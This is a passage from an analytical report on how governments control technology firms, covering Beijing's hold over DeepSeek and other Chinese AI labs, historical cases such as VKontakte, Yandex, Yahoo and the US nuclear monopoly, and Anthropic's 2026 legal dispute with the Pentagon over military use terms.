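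The second round followed the same design on a larger scale. It raised about 105.5 billion yuan, which The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* put at nearly $16 billion, and it valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). Thirty-one investors joined a new partnership, again without votes. Liang's company manages that one too, although it supplied only 0.0001 per cent of the capital, as 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reported. DeepSeek has not confirmed the sums, which come from press reports, but the shareholdings are in the public business registry. 中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) listed them after the change of 17 November:

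| Shareholder | Stake | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership that predates the October round | 49.70% | Almost certainly Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng personally | 25.60% | Liang |
| Partnership of second-round investors | 17.27% | Liang, through the managing partner |
| Partnership of first-round investors | 7.04% | Liang, through the managing partner |
| National AI fund | 0.39% | The fund |

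The entry for Ningbo Cheng'en is an inference. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts Liang's direct and indirect holdings at 67.42 per cent of DeepSeek, a figure he could hardly reach without owning most of Ningbo Cheng'en. If he also votes Ningbo Cheng'en's shares in DeepSeek, the state fund is the only shareholder he doesn't control.

### What 0.39 per cent can do

The fund can't outvote Liang. Major changes to a Chinese company, such as a new charter or a merger, need two-thirds of the votes, and Liang has far more than that. The fund may propose a director as a state shareholder, but Liang could vote down any nominee. The fund also can't use its shares to choose what DeepSeek trains, delay a model or replace the chief executive.

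The terms also differ from those of a golden share, such as the one at ByteDance, where the state paid a token price and received a board seat. In June the fund paid about 980 million yuan for a stake in DeepSeek that 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) put at 0.28 per cent. That implies a value of about 350 billion yuan for the whole company, almost exactly the figure in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), which came from the stock-exchange filing of a luggage maker that had also invested. The state therefore paid about the same price per share as the luggage maker. In October the fund bought more shares, which would have cost roughly another billion yuan at the round's price. No board seat or veto has been made public, but DeepSeek hasn't published its shareholder agreement, which could include a veto.

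The stake still benefits both sides. The fund can attend shareholder meetings and ask questions in its own name, which none of the other outside investors can do. Without a lock-up, it could sell its shares at any time, and other investors and local officials would probably take a sale as a warning. DeepSeek gains a state backer, and state backing has helped other private Chinese firms obtain licences. But the Chinese government could already inspect or punish DeepSeek before it owned any of the company.

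State companies hold considerably more of DeepSeek through the second partnership. State capital reportedly supplied 27 per cent of the October round. That is plausible, because the registry shows that the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom, together with vehicles linked to Citic Securities, China Life and the investment bank CICC, hold about a quarter of the partnership. Their combined stake is between 4 and 5 per cent of DeepSeek, and Liang votes the shares.

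State investors had to accept DeepSeek's terms like everyone else. People close to the deal told 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, that DeepSeek vetted its backers, turned down at least one that several fund managers wanted to bring in, and gave investors few documents. Some investors asked for better terms and learned that there was essentially nothing to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from joining such a structure. These accounts are anonymous, but they are consistent with the registry, which shows no state company with a direct holding apart from the fund.

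A stock-market listing may soon give the government a stronger hold over DeepSeek. The company has reportedly hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai, with an application planned for the end of 2026 and trading in 2027. The listing will need official approval, so DeepSeek will have good reason to avoid displeasing officials while it waits. Approval can also be withdrawn late, as Ant Group's was just before its planned listing.

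### Permission to travel

Travel controls affect the labs much more directly than the shareholdings do. They are also harder to verify, because most of what outsiders know about them comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

The first step came in March 2025, when officials reportedly advised AI executives against visiting the United States for fear of data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Some DeepSeek staff have also reportedly handed over their passports, but this is the weakest of these claims, and Noqta's *China Limits Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at DeepSeek, Alibaba* (2026) repeats it only second-hand. Even if it is true, an employer that collects passports may be following an official order or anticipating one.

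By 2026 the advice had become a requirement. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before going abroad. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists, key academics and managers of state-owned companies, but extending them to private firms was new. According to Business Today (2026), officials pick people by their importance to national technology priorities rather than by job title alone, so an engineer may be on the list while a more senior manager isn't. Nobody has published the list or the criteria.

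In late September Bloomberg reported that the controls had been extended to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need permission even for short trips, according to InternetUA's summary, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about this, and officials expect to add more names. The restrictions are presumably meant to prevent defections, since executives are much less likely to defect if their families have to stay behind.

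China also has a public rule on stopping citizens from leaving the country, but it covers a different situation. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced the regulation, Order No. 841, on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other central authorities to stop a citizen from leaving who has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, lawyers at the firm Han Kun (2026), point out that a violation must come first, that the authorities must give written notice of the facts, and that nobody may be stopped from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer.

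On that reading, Article 4 can't justify the approvals that Bloomberg described, which depend on those two things. Either the approvals have another legal basis or officials are telling people to ask first without one. The article is also loosely worded. The text that Sinocism translated limits other exit bans to between six months and three years but sets no limit for technology cases. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, told AFP that the outside world will learn how China uses the rules only once there are cases.

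The public rule is closer to regulation. The private approvals look more like capture, because they give the state a say over staff that no lab granted it and that no published rule describes. But no lab has complained in public, and a founder who also worries about rivals poaching his researchers may not mind the controls much.

### How the Manus deal ended

Manus is the clearest case of Beijing overruling an AI company. The firm makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It began in China but moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Meta bought it for about $2 billion. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Chinese officials demanded that Meta undo the purchase and stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China. Bloomberg later reported that China had made Meta undo the deal.

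Both companies had agreed to the sale, so the state clearly acted against their wishes. The case also shows why control over people matters. Neither Meta nor Manus had its headquarters in China, so a Chinese order to unwind the sale might have been hard to enforce if the founders had not been within reach of the Chinese police. A lab that wants to escape Beijing's control has to move its people as well as its registered office, and since the spring it may need permission to move the people.

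New rules on outbound investment followed on 1 June and took effect on 1 July. They let China's cabinet, the State Council, review overseas investments and asset transfers that may affect national security, order an investor to sell its shares or stop investing, and impose fines, according to The Jerusalem Post. The rules also forbid companies to get around a ban on exporting technology by sending technical staff abroad, arranging for them to work or train there, or giving technical guidance across the border, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* explained.

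These rules are public and general, so they are regulation in form. In practice they leave officials a lot of discretion, because they don't specify which deals count as a threat to national security. A founder planning to sell to a foreign buyer would have to ask officials whether the deal is allowed. The next deal like Manus's will probably end before a contract is signed, and outsiders may never hear of it.

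Beijing wants a similar say over the technology itself. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but that the controls would cover transferring a model or running it on servers abroad. This matters to DeepSeek because it publishes its weights for anyone to download. A state-media account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had completed a registration process for open releases and overseas licensing, so officials seem willing to let open releases continue for now.

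### Pressure to use Chinese chips

Beijing has had less success with chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, make the best ones for training AI models, and the US government restricts their sale to China. Chinese officials want the labs to buy from domestic makers such as Huawei instead. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Training kept failing, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model, which is less demanding.

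Officials then began restricting which chips companies could buy. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported guidance that new data centres with state funding must use only domestic chips. The Decoder cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that Chinese makers hold 41 per cent of the country's market for AI chips. US restrictions explain part of that share, since Chinese labs that can't legally buy Nvidia's best products have to find other suppliers whatever Beijing wants.

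DeepSeek apparently still depends on Nvidia. In July 2026, remarks attributed to Liang at an investor meeting spread online, and Chinese media reported that he had talked about this dependence and about China's persistent lag behind the United States. DeepSeek then suspended its second funding round. Fan and Li could not verify the transcript, and their sources attributed the pause partly to Liang's annoyance at the leak (*DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, 2026). No evidence of an official reprimand has emerged, though the remarks were awkward for a government that promotes Chinese chips. The round went ahead at about twice its original target.

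Much of the new money will go on computing power. DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, according to *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) in the Global Times, a state newspaper. The chips it installs there should show how far the pressure to use domestic ones has worked. So far the labs seem to have resisted except where domestic chips were good enough, and the government has tolerated this because it also wants strong models.

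### State money in the other labs

DeepSeek could set its own terms because its founder was rich and many investors wanted to back it. Most Chinese start-ups are in a weaker position. The state and bodies linked to it provided over 90 per cent of the money committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from about 79 per cent in 2021, according to Zerone data cited in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). Foreign and private investors had retreated. In January 2025, the US government began barring Americans from investing in Chinese AI companies, and China has since imposed its own limits on American investment.

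The 90 per cent figure measures what investors promised to funds, not the share of China's start-ups that the state owns. The money comes from national funds, city governments and state-owned companies, and private managers invest some of it. A city fund usually wants jobs and a local office more than a say in research. Still, a founder who needs capital in China will very probably take some from the state, and will find that money hard to replace if an official is displeased.

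Three other labs show how much the mixture varies:

- Zhipu, a Beijing lab, has relied on state money more openly than DeepSeek. In March 2025 alone, Reuters reported investments from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. It has since listed in Hong Kong and was worth $95 billion in June 2026, so it can now raise money from the public as well.
- Moonshot, valued at $30 billion in June, grew mainly on private capital, with Alibaba as a major early backer. It is exposed through regulators instead. In September the internet regulator was reportedly checking whether Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.
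- Alibaba pays for its AI work from its own profits and needs no state fund. But it has the most to lose, with shopping, payments and cloud businesses that officials can penalise, as they did in 2021. Its AI staff are also among those who reportedly need approval to travel.

The travel approvals and the checks on user data fall on labs that officials consider important, whoever owns them. They don't follow ownership, which would put Zhipu under the tightest control and Alibaba under the loosest.

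### Nationalised in all but name?

On one reading, China's leading labs are already state assets. Their best people need permission to leave, their founders can't sell to foreigners, officials influence which chips they buy, and state companies hold a growing share of their equity. The controls also tightened throughout 2026, from the Manus order in April to the family travel rules in September. On this view, Liang's 67 per cent matters little, because he holds it only as long as the party finds him useful.

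The other reading is that Beijing controls the labs loosely because it needs their researchers. Damien Ma of the think tank Carnegie China told a Singapore newspaper that, for keeping talent, "carrots are more important than sticks". Bloomberg similarly argued that the travel controls may push ambitious young researchers to choose early between a career in China and one abroad. Approval lists cannot stop those who leave at 22, before they know anything sensitive. The government also let DeepSeek refuse state investors' terms, return to Nvidia chips and keep publishing its model weights.

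Beijing's fear of losing talent can't fully explain why the labs still have some freedom, because a government guided mainly by that fear probably wouldn't have extended travel controls to researchers' children. A simpler explanation is that the labs are already doing what the party wants. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would work on whatever makes its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. Beijing wants the same thing, so it has had little reason to interfere.

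The evidence is fairly clear about particular decisions, although neither reading fits the whole firm. Beijing has strong control over whether researchers, companies and, if the October proposal becomes law, models can leave the country. It has some influence over chips. There is no good evidence that officials choose what DeepSeek trains, whom it hires or how it spends its money, and its shareholder register gives them no means of doing so. "Nationalised" is therefore too strong for DeepSeek, although the state has probably taken control of decisions to sell Chinese AI companies abroad.

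DeepSeek's open releases would be a good test of how much further Beijing's control extends. Liang, the lab's founder, has publicly tied open release to its purpose and promised investors that it will keep publishing its models. The proposed export controls would let officials stop it. If they refuse permission to release a strong model and DeepSeek keeps it private, Beijing will have overruled the lab on that commitment.

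## How have other governments taken control of technology firms?

The Russian state gained control of VKontakte, the country's largest social network, after businessmen close to the Kremlin bought out its shareholders. The state's hold over Yandex, Russia's largest search company, began with a share that cost one euro. The United States has used more formal means. In 1946 Congress put nearly all work on atomic energy under state ownership, and in 2008 a secret court ordered Yahoo to help the government monitor its users' accounts.

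### VKontakte: new owners, then a new chief executive

Pavel Durov founded the Russian social network VKontakte in 2006 and was its chief executive. In December 2011 opposition groups were using the site to organise protests, and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, asked the company to deactivate groups that had posted calls for riots and revolution. Voice of America's *Russian Social Network Rejects Calls to Block Opposition Groups* (2011) reported that VKontakte publicly refused. Durov also tweeted the FSB's letter with a photo of a dog with its tongue out. He said in Motherboard's *V for VKontakte* that days later armed men in camouflage came to his flat, shouted through the door and left after an hour.

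Durov said his reasons were commercial. He argued that if Russian sites censored their users and foreign sites didn't, the users would leave. The authorities mostly left him alone until April 2013, when police accused him of driving a car that had run over an officer's foot. They raided the company's offices on 16 April. The next day, two of the original investors announced that they had sold their combined 48 per cent stake to United Capital Partners (UCP), a Moscow investment firm whose president was a friend of Vladimir Putin. Durov left for the United States, and the police dropped the case. Most of the other shares belonged to Mail.Ru, an internet group controlled by the billionaire Alisher Usmanov, so Kremlin allies now held 88 per cent of VKontakte and Durov held 12 per cent.

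On 13 December 2013 the FSB demanded personal details of people who ran VKontakte groups supporting the Euromaidan protests in Ukraine. Durov refused again, and in January he sold his 12 per cent stake to the head of a mobile operator part-owned by Usmanov. He later said the dispute with the FSB had forced him to sell, according to The Moscow Times' *Vkontakte Founder Says Sold Shares Due to FSB Pressure* (2014). Institutional Investor's *Kremlin Leans on Russian Zuckerberg for Ukraine Secrets* quotes him as calling property in Russia "a lever for pressure on its owner".

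He stayed on as chief executive without any shares. On 13 March 2014 prosecutors told him to close a group run by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny or have the whole site blocked, and he refused that too. On 1 April he announced his resignation, which he called a joke two days later. On 22 April he learned from the press that the board had enforced the resignation because he had not withdrawn his letter according to the rules.

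Some evidence counts against Durov's claim that the state removed him for protecting his users. The investors who sold in 2013 had fallen out with him, and UCP was in litigation with him over Telegram, the messaging service he had started on the side. East-West Digital News' *Vkontakte founder forced to resign after revealing anti-Maidan pressure from FSB* reported that one shareholder, an investment fund, denied approving his dismissal. The Moscow Times (2013) reported that an opposition newspaper had published a letter in which Durov apparently offered the Kremlin ideas for using VKontakte against the opposition in 2011. Many people thought the letter was fake, but if it was genuine, Durov was cooperating in private while refusing in public. Still, a commercial dispute doesn't explain the raid or the abandoned police case, and he lost his job less than six weeks after his last refusal.

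In September 2014 Mail.Ru bought UCP's 48 per cent stake in VKontakte for $1.47 billion, according to Mail.Ru Group (2014), and funded part of the price with a loan from the state-controlled Gazprombank. The state itself took over only in December 2021, after private owners had run VKontakte without Durov for more than seven years. That month Usmanov's holding company sold 57.3 per cent of the voting shares in VKontakte's parent group to Sogaz, which Euronews' *Russia's VK internet group sold to company linked to Putin ally* (2021) described as a state-run insurer. The new chief executive was the son of the Kremlin's deputy chief of staff, according to The Bell's *Russia takes direct control of top social media networks*.

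VK now gives the security services much of what Durov refused. It has joined a register of platforms that must provide user data to the FSB and police on request. To measure VK's censorship, Citizen Lab's *Not OK on VK* (2023) compared its search results in Russia, Ukraine and Canada for about 700,000 Wikipedia article titles. VK had blocked 94,942 videos, 1,569 community accounts and 787 personal accounts for users in Russia, often because their owners had criticised Putin or the invasion of Ukraine. VK received takedown orders 30 times as often in the eight months after the invasion as before it. The increase was due much more to the war than to VK's ownership, and Citizen Lab had no comparable measurements from Durov's time. But no VK executive is known to have fought the orders in public as he did.

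Russia has since made VK's products hard to avoid. Every new phone sold there from September 2025 must come with Max, a VK messaging app, preinstalled. Russia has also blocked Signal and WhatsApp and restricted Telegram. InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026), based on nine weeks of reading the app's traffic, found that VK can change how Max behaves for individual users.

### Yandex: a veto that grew

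Yandex gave the Russian state some control over the company before anyone tried to change its owners. In 2009 its Dutch parent company issued a golden share and sold it for one euro to Sberbank, the largest state-owned bank. The share gave its holder only one right, a veto over the sale of more than 25 per cent of Yandex, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Sells Golden Share to Sberbank*. Yandex chose the buyer through a tender among state companies, and Sberbank won partly because it had no direct interest in the internet or the media. The Moscow Times (2019) later wrote that Yandex had been forced into the sale. Both accounts may be right, since a company forced to sell such a share could still choose the least intrusive buyer.

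The Kremlin was mainly interested in Yandex's news service, which chose headlines automatically and showed the top five on the most visited page of the Russian internet. A law that took effect in 2017 made large news aggregators liable for false stories unless the stories came from outlets registered with the state. Yandex therefore dropped unregistered outlets, which narrowed the algorithm's choice of stories without officials having to edit the headlines.

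In July 2019 a member of parliament, Anton Gorelkin, proposed capping foreign ownership of "significant information resources" at 20 per cent. Yandex had listed in New York in 2011, and its foreign ownership was well above that. In November the company offered a compromise, a Public Interest Foundation that would take over the golden share, with wider powers. *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure* reported that the foundation would have a board of 11 Russian citizens and could stop any investor from acquiring more than 10 per cent of the votes. Cordell (2019) added that its veto would cover various business deals and governance matters. Gorelkin then withdrew his bill. The state had gained most of what the law would have given it without passing it, and Yandex kept its foreign shareholders and its management.

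The arrangement ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within days Lev Gershenzon, a former head of the news service, accused the service of hiding the war from its readers and urged his old colleagues to quit. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, resigned in June after the European Union sanctioned him, and Yandex sold the news service to VK in September. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent sold the whole Russian business to a group of its managers and Russian investors for a little over $5 billion. At the time, Moscow required companies from "unfriendly" countries to sell at no more than half of market value. The parent kept a few foreign units, which became the AI cloud company Nebius.

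The foundation's veto continued after a new Russian parent replaced the company that had agreed to it. According to Interfax's *Public Interest Foundation to remain owner of 'golden share' in Russian Yandex*, the foundation was also to hold a golden share in the new parent, and a managers' fund would hold a second share with special rights.

### Yahoo: a court order that nobody could see

Yahoo lost a dispute with the US government, though its owners and managers did not change. The Protect America Act of August 2007 let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence order communications companies to help monitor people believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each person. In November they served Yahoo with such orders, called directives. Yahoo's lawyers replied the same day that the Act probably violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, and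 that the company would not help unless a court ordered it to.

The government went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance cases in secret. *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (Olsen, 2014), a sworn statement by the Justice Department official in charge of intelligence matters, describes what followed. The court ruled for the government on 25 April 2008. Yahoo's lawyers could read a censored copy of the 98-page opinion on 29 April, but couldn't take notes on a page about the help Yahoo had to provide. They received their own copy on 5 May, with a demand for an answer by that evening. The government then gave them one more day, and Yahoo replied that it would not comply until the court ruled on its request to suspend the order during an appeal.

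In the *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014), filed in 2008 and kept secret for six years, the US Department of Justice asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if Yahoo still refused to comply with a court order after losing its request to suspend it. Yahoo's lawyers later calculated that the fine would have come to more than $25 million in the first month and $400 million in the second, according to Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA*. A judge refused to suspend the order on 9 May 2008, and Yahoo filed a compliance report on 14 May, according to the docket in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Directives to Yahoo Inc* (2014). Yahoo lost its appeal that August.

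The government had a reasonable case. Two courts found the directives lawful. The *Statement by the U.S. Department of Justice* lists the safeguards the courts relied on, such as procedures to limit what agencies kept about Americans. Officials asked for the fine only after Yahoo had lost in court. In July 2008, Congress replaced the Act with a stricter one, under which a judge must find that an American abroad is a foreign power or its agent before the government may target them.

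But Yahoo had to argue against evidence it couldn't see. The judge let the government file a classified appendix and did not order it to give Yahoo's lawyers even a censored version, although they had security clearances. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion*, he also criticised the government for altering the documents behind the directives without properly telling the court. The appeal court published its ruling in January 2009 without naming Yahoo, which could not identify itself as the company involved until 2013. Meanwhile, the government showed papers from the case to other technology firms to persuade them to comply, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*.

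The Yahoo case is closer to regulation than to capture, because Congress had passed the Act openly and judges reviewed the orders. The public could read the Act but couldn't find out how officials were applying it or that a company had objected.

Yahoo did not fight the next order, a classified 2015 directive to search all incoming email for a particular set of characters. Executives complied partly because they expected to lose in court, according to Fortune's *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions* (2016), which relied on anonymous former employees. They had the email engineers write the program without telling the security team, which found it within weeks and at first thought it was the work of hackers. Alex Stamos, the security chief, resigned and told his staff that a programming flaw could have let outsiders read the stored messages.

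### The nuclear monopoly

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress took control of the whole of nuclear technology. The Act set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that could make it. Private firms still did much of the work. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium plant at Hanford as a contractor, using government material in government buildings.

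Section 11 of US Congress' *Act of August 1, 1946, Public Law No. 585* (1946) removed most of the reward for private invention in atomic energy. It barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing patents of that kind with compensation. A company with a good idea for a reactor could offer it only to the Atomic Energy Commission.

The secrecy rules went further than ordinary classification. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered nearly everything about weapons, fissile material and nuclear power. This information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person was a private scientist who had never worked for the government. Congress intended the commission to share industrial knowledge with other countries once safeguards against misuse existed, but until then the Act shut out even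 close allies. Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the American bomb, developed its own and tested it in 1952.

Safety oversight was internal to the commission, which made the material, paid for the reactors and judged whether they were safe. Outsiders had no right to see its reasoning, though its expert advisers reviewed reactor designs from 1947 and could be strict about where to build. Under President Truman, the civilian commission also kept almost the whole weapons stockpile out of military hands, for fear that the armed forces might use it prematurely, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. President Eisenhower later transferred most of it to the military.

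The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under licence, patent civilian inventions and apply for access to restricted data. The government owned the fuel until 1964. Licensing also gave outsiders their first real chance to examine nuclear safety, because a company that wanted to build a reactor had to submit a safety case, and local opponents could demand a hearing. But the Atomic Energy Commission still promoted the industry it regulated, and Congress did not separate the two jobs until 1974, when it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new regulator had no authority over most of the government's own reactors and weapons plants.

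### Which decisions the state took first

Governments wanted the names of VKontakte's protest organisers, control over the headlines on Yandex's front page and the contents of Yahoo accounts. These demands concerned information and how the services could be used, and only VKontakte's repeated refusals were followed by a change in ownership and leadership. Yandex first lost the right to sell itself freely and later lost its news service. Yahoo lost only the power to withhold its users' data. Congress, by contrast, took control of nearly every decision about nuclear technology at once, which was easier because there was no private industry to resist.

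Founders mattered most where one person was refusing the state's demands. At VKontakte, Durov had no veto and, by the end, no shares, so the new owners could replace him without changing anything else at the company. Volozh's exit from Yandex is much weaker evidence of state control because European sanctions prompted it, and several Chinese founders who stepped back during the campaign of 2020–2022 gave personal reasons. Whether the successor grants what the founder refused is a better test of state control than the founder's departure. Durov's successors did grant it, and after that hardly anyone remained inside VKontakte to object.

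Liang Wenfeng's voting control of DeepSeek protects him from the kind of buyout in which Durov lost his company. But because of that control, a government that wants to change DeepSeek's policy would have to pressure Liang himself, as the Russian police did with Durov.

### Where AI labs differ

VKontakte kept its value without Durov because its users' friends were still there. An AI lab depends much more on its researchers. If they leave after a takeover, the government still has the current model, but that model may be out of date within a year. Durov went on to build Telegram into one of VK's main competitors, and in July 2026 the FSB charged him with aiding terrorism, according to OCCRP's *Russia Charges Telegram Founder Durov With Aiding Terrorism* (2026). A government aware of this case may treat a lab's staff more gently, or may stop them from leaving, as China has begun to do.

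A single concession is also more serious when it involves handing over model weights. The US government had to give Yahoo a list of accounts each time it wanted data, so the company knew what the government was asking for. A lab that has handed over its weights gets no such notice when the government puts them to a new use.

The nuclear comparison is the weakest of the four. The US government had invented the industry, employed most of the experts and owned the factories before it passed the 1946 Act. Private investors built the AI labs, which already have customers around the world, so a similar law today would mean taking over working businesses, as Truman tried to do with the steel mills in 1952. Fissile material is also rare and hard to make. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, since few factories can produce them, but they are already in private data centres in many countries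 and have many other uses. Secrecy would be even harder to impose, because researchers have published much of what it takes to train a strong model, and labs such as DeepSeek release their model weights for free.

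## Can an American AI lab refuse the military's terms?

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and has not given way since, but the Pentagon has shut it out of defence work. No law obliged Anthropic to sell to the military on those terms, and it was not defying a court order, as Yahoo was in 2008. Officials therefore turned to penalties, and federal judges have disagreed about whether they were lawful.

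### From negotiation to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's 59-page ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Kapoor noted in *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic* (2026) that no other AI firm had clearance for confidential military work before the dispute.

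In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools. It told Anthropic to remove every use restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, and by January its military terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept two bans that had always been in those terms, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

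Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. Any manufacturer might warn about its product's limits. It is easier to see why officials resented hearing the surveillance argument from a supplier, because it is closer to a political judgement about what the law should forbid.

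On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept such a clause. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government has not disputed it.

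The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. Governments have mostly used it to get their own orders filled first, though the 2023 order on sharing AI safety-test results also relied on it. Hegseth's proposed use would have gone further, because a priority order normally obliges a company to supply what it already sells, and Anthropic did not sell a version of Claude without these two bans. It's therefore far from clear that the Act would have worked. The Pentagon dropped the idea and chose the other threat. Lin later counted the episode against the government, because using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before officials called it a danger.

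### The penalties

Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

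Agencies began to comply within hours. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury followed on Monday.

The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing that "we are very close here". Michael was therefore describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat in the same week that he was trying to agree a contract with it. He may have seen the designation as leverage, but Congress did not write these laws for that purpose.

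### Two statutes and two lawsuits

Hegseth used two laws at once. Congress wrote the first, 10 USC 3252, because it feared that hostile suppliers might slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. The second, 41 USC 4713, is part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explains how it works in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) Before using either law, officials must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

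| | 10 USC 3252 | 41 USC 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information-technology product |
| What officials may do | Exclude the supplier from work on national security systems | Bar the supplier from the agency's contracts, and from subcontracts for the agency's work |
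| Whom they must notify | Congress | The supplier, in advance unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result so far | Lin struck down the designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 |

Neither law lets the Pentagon bar contractors from dealing with a company in work unrelated to their Pentagon contracts. Hegseth issued such an order, but the government eventually conceded in Lin's court that it had no basis in statute.

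Only a court in Washington can review action taken under the 2018 law, so Anthropic had to split its challenge. On 9 March it filed a petition there against the 4713 designation and a lawsuit in San Francisco against the 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. The split favoured the Pentagon, because Anthropic had to win both cases to return to defence work.

### What the courts decided

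Lin suspended all the measures before her on 26 March, though she left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court management of military supply during a war. They also thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, so they agreed to decide the case quickly. MeriTalk explained that, in the meantime, Anthropic could work for other agencies but not the Pentagon, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

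At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) quoted Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic. The Pentagon reconsidered and reaffirmed its decision on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition against the reaffirmation (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026), and the court joined it to the first.

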